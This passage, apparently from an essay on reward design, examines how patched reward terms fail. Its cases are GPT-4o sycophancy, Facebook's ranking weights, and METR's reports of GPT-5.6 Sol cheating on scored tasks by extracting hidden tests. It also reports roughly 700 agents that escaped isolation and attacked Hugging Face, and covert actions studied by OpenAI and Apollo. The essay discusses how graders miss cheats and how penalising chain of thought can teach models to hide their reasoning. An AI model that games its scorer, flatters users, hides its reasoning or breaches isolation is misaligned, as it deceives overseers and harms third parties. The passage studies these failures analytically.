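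OpenAI fixed the problem by undoing the whole update rather than trying to save it with a penalty for flattery. Most of the changes it promised afterwards concern testing. It would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on impressions, and allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when the metrics look good. OpenAI also planned to revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles Hibbard's response when Powell raised the electrode example, and it has a similar weakness. A year of flattery might keep someone satisfied for that year, even if one flattering answer might not. Neither account reports how the revised feedback performed.

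### What the GPT-4o case can establish

The case is weaker evidence about patches than it first appears. OpenAI doesn't describe the thumbs-up signal as a repair for any particular fault in the earlier reward, so it is an added term but perhaps not a patch. OpenAI also shipped and withdrew several changes together, so the recovery doesn't show which one caused the problem. OpenAI says only that each "may have played a part". The company has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

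The two accounts also differ in emphasis. In the first, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback, and says it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. In the second, it describes the ratings as an additional reward signal and blames the combination. Both could be true if OpenAI had used the ratings differently before, but it doesn't explain how in either account.

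To isolate the effect of the added signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, changing nothing else, and measure sycophancy in both. In the controlled experiments with simulated users, ratings were enough to teach a chatbot to encourage and deceive people, so the added signal is a plausible cause. But that chatbot had no primary reward signal to counteract the ratings.

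If OpenAI's explanation is roughly right, the update shows that an added reward term can go wrong in a product with hundreds of millions of users, even when its makers have a sensible reason for adding it and test the result. The update is much weaker evidence about whether added terms tend to fail as optimisation pressure grows. Judging that would require measurements from several points in training, like the curves researchers plot for reward models, and OpenAI has not published them.

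### Five likes for an angry face

Facebook's engineers adjusted one signal repeatedly over about three years, and their colleagues studied some of the results. The company doesn't publish the weights in its ranking formula, but the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructs the history of those weights from internal documents.

Facebook's news feed gives each post a score for each user and generally shows the highest-scoring posts first. The score combines many signals, such as likes, comments and shares. In 2017, worried that people were posting and talking to each other less, Facebook made each of its five recently added emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") worth five likes. It reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and so indicates a stronger response. This was clearly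 a patch to the existing score, unlike the thumbs-up signal.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the *Post* for focusing on anger when Facebook had given all five emoji the same extra weight. The complaint is fair, and it makes the case more instructive because it shows that Facebook could reward anger without anyone there wanting angrier users. The engineers rewarded strong reactions, and anger is one of them. Some people even used the angry emoji to object to a post, as Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once suggested they could, and the ranking formula counted the objection as five points in the post's favour.

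An invented pair of posts shows what the weight does. A family photograph gets 100 likes and 2 "love" reactions, and a misleading political story gets 40 likes and 20 "angry" ones. At five likes per reaction, the story wins by 140 to 110. At four it still wins, by 120 to 108. The order changes only when a reaction is worth less than about 3.3 likes. Facebook lowered the weight in these steps:

| When | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | What the company's staff reported |
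|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | An early warning that the weight might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait |
| 2018 | 4 | In 2019, angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news |
| 2020 | 1.5 | No separate result |
| September 2020 | 0 | Less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, with no change in how active users were |

The 2019 finding describes the situation after the weight was cut from five to four, so it doesn't show whether the cut helped. The weights of all the reactions were cut to 1.5 after further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

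According to a document from 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even if each angry click counted as five likes, together they would have carried only about 3 percent as much weight as the likes. They can't have made much difference to a typical post, but they mattered for the posts that attracted many of them, which were disproportionately the bad ones. An engineer who looked only at averages could easily have thought the weight harmless.

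Removing the signal seems to have worked. Facebook's data scientists found no drop in activity alongside the improvement, and a spokesperson told Merrill and Oremus in October 2021 that the weight was still zero. The evidence is limited because Facebook changed other signals in the same round of adjustments, for example by raising "love" and "sad" to two likes, and the *Post* gives no percentages for the improvement. Still, Facebook has a measured result, which the GPT-4o case lacks.

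The Facebook case is stronger evidence for deleting a bad reward term than for adding a good one. Deleting the term also took a long time. In 2019 employees proposed lowering the value of the reactions that appeared most often on toxic posts, but managers stopped a plan to do so worldwide because they didn't want to distinguish between emotions. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the *Washington Post*'s findings, managers had a mixed record of responding to such concerns. So the delay was partly political, and a better theory of reward design wouldn't have shortened it.

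### A penalty that was too small for the highest scores

The same documents describe a patch that failed because it was too weak for the highest-scoring posts. When Facebook's software judged a post to be harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving its score pushed it well down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. Halving a score of a billion left 500 million, so the post stayed at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Bringing such a score down to 300 would have taken 22 halvings.

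The penalty worked on typical posts but failed on the highest-scoring ones, which most people would see. A designer who tested it on a random sample would probably have approved it. Heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty fail in much the same way, and capping the score helps there too. Facebook eventually capped one part of the score. It had valued live video at up to 600 times as much as other posts, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, it limited the multiple to 60.

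In April 2019, Facebook also introduced a penalty for posts that received a disproportionate share of angry reactions. Angry reactions were still earning those posts extra points, so the penalty would be the most useful test of a patch in this history, but the documents don't make clear where Facebook used it or what effect it had.

People who wanted a large audience were optimising against the formula too. A comment containing only a full stop could count for as much as 15 likes, and users posted such comments to push things up the feed. In 2020 Facebook stopped counting single-character comments. The nearest unblocked strategy would be to type two characters, but Merrill and Oremus don't report whether anyone did. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told them that any optimisation will be exploited in some ways, and that the company has a team to track these down. He realistically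 treats patching as permanent maintenance. This can be good enough for a news feed, because engineers keep control of the formula and can keep changing it.

### When a program decides what counts as success

By 2026 developers were training and testing many models on tasks that a program scores, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the *50 percent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

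GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to extract information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

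| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

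A far more serious incident happened a month later, when AI agents were taking a hacking test scored by a program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had made contact. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seemed to do this mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and much less to steal the answers.

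These two reports are good evidence that capable models will search for ways to satisfy a scorer without doing the task, but poor evidence about patches, because neither covers a reward both before and after someone changed it. METR tested finished models, and its investigation of the attack didn't cover earlier incidents in training. A model that looks for weaknesses in a test's scorer may have learned to do so from flawed rewards in training, but the reports don't establish this. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into whether misbehaviour traces back to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the cause.

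METR's usual rule corrects a flawed score by counting each detected cheat as zero, so it works only as well as METR can detect cheating. Any cheat that went unnoticed still counts as a success, so even the time horizon of 11.3 hours could be too high. In a test, this only makes the measurement less accurate, but if a developer used the same rule in training, it would reward the model for cheating in ways the developer can't detect.

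### Fixes with a measured result

According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was too large or too vague, to make it less likely to cheat or pretend it had finished. OpenAI said these measures weren't perfect.

The high rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same series, is weak evidence that the fix didn't last. OpenAI could have changed much else in between, and longer or harder tasks give a model more opportunity and more incentive to cheat. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same tasks.

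The same post reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reduced *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written principles against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

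The reduction was roughly thirtyfold and held across diverse tests. But rare, serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at noticing that they were being tested. OpenAI describes the method as teaching models to apply a written specification, not as adding a penalty to an existing reward, so it belongs with the automated repairs that taught a model good behaviour by example. The result is evidence that training can greatly reduce a known fault, but it doesn't show whether a patched reward would have done as well.

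OpenAI expects scheming to arise when training makes a model trade off competing objectives. It compares such a model to a stock trader who wants to earn as much as possible in a heavily regulated market. A trader without integrity may break the law and hide it, because that pays better than obeying. The law works like a penalty added to his objective, and it gives him a reason to avoid getting caught as well as a reason to comply.

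### Penalising hacks without grading the reasoning

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers check and clean up their training tasks so that reward hacks don't earn reward. It also recommends that they tune their *graders*, the automated systems that score a model's attempts, to penalise a model that tries to exploit its test environment.

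Cleaning up the tasks makes the proxy itself more accurate, while the penalty is a patch whose effect depends on how often the grader detects cheating. In a hypothetical example, an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30 percent of the time and a cheat succeeds 90 percent of the time. A success earns 1 point and a failure earns nothing, but the grader gives −1 whenever it detects cheating.

| Chance that the grader detects the cheat | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
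|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 32% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 50% | −0.05 | 0.30 |

If a grader catches half of a model's cheats, the model does better by being honest. But if the model finds another way to cheat that the grader catches only a tenth of the time, cheating becomes the better choice again. A larger penalty would help, since at −10 even a 10 percent chance of detection makes cheating the worse choice. But it would also do more harm whenever the grader mistakenly flagged an honest attempt, and it wouldn't discourage cheating that the grader can't detect.

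Cheating is often easiest to detect in the model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A model that plans to extract the hidden tests may write that it is going to. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that automated graders not see this reasoning at all. The company has decided not to penalize bad intentions in the reasoning, although such a penalty would be easy to add and would probably look successful at first.

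The reason is that the model could raise its score just by changing what it writes. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, an earlier OpenAI post, warns that if a reward evaluates the chain of thought, models may learn to produce misleading reasoning. A model that did so would move from the bottom row of the table towards the top without cheating any less. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers had already seen a penalty hide the signs of cheating. Developers also use the reasoning to monitor their models during and after training, so penalizing it could deprive them of a source of information they would need to notice the damage.

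Without the term, the grader has no access to the reasoning, so it will give full reward to some cheats that the reasoning would have revealed. People can still read the reasoning and use what they find to fix the task, though this takes longer than an automatic penalty. If developers keep changing the training until they stop finding bad intentions in the reasoning, they also put some indirect pressure on it.

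OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule in some training runs for recent models by giving graders access to the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the company's evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and its reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis. A small amount of such pressure may therefore do little harm, but accidental grading in a few runs doesn't show what a deliberate and sustained penalty would do.

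METR considers OpenAI's refusal to train against its models' reasoning one of the company's better safety practices. It found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A developer would see detected cheating fall whether a patch had worked or had taught the model to hide its cheating.

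Outsiders can't distinguish these cases by testing a finished model, because they need to know what the training rewarded. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that give four outside groups some access to this information. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls short of what the company's chief executive had promised. Still, Apollo Research is to examine training data and records of training interventions, and to assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the report, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.
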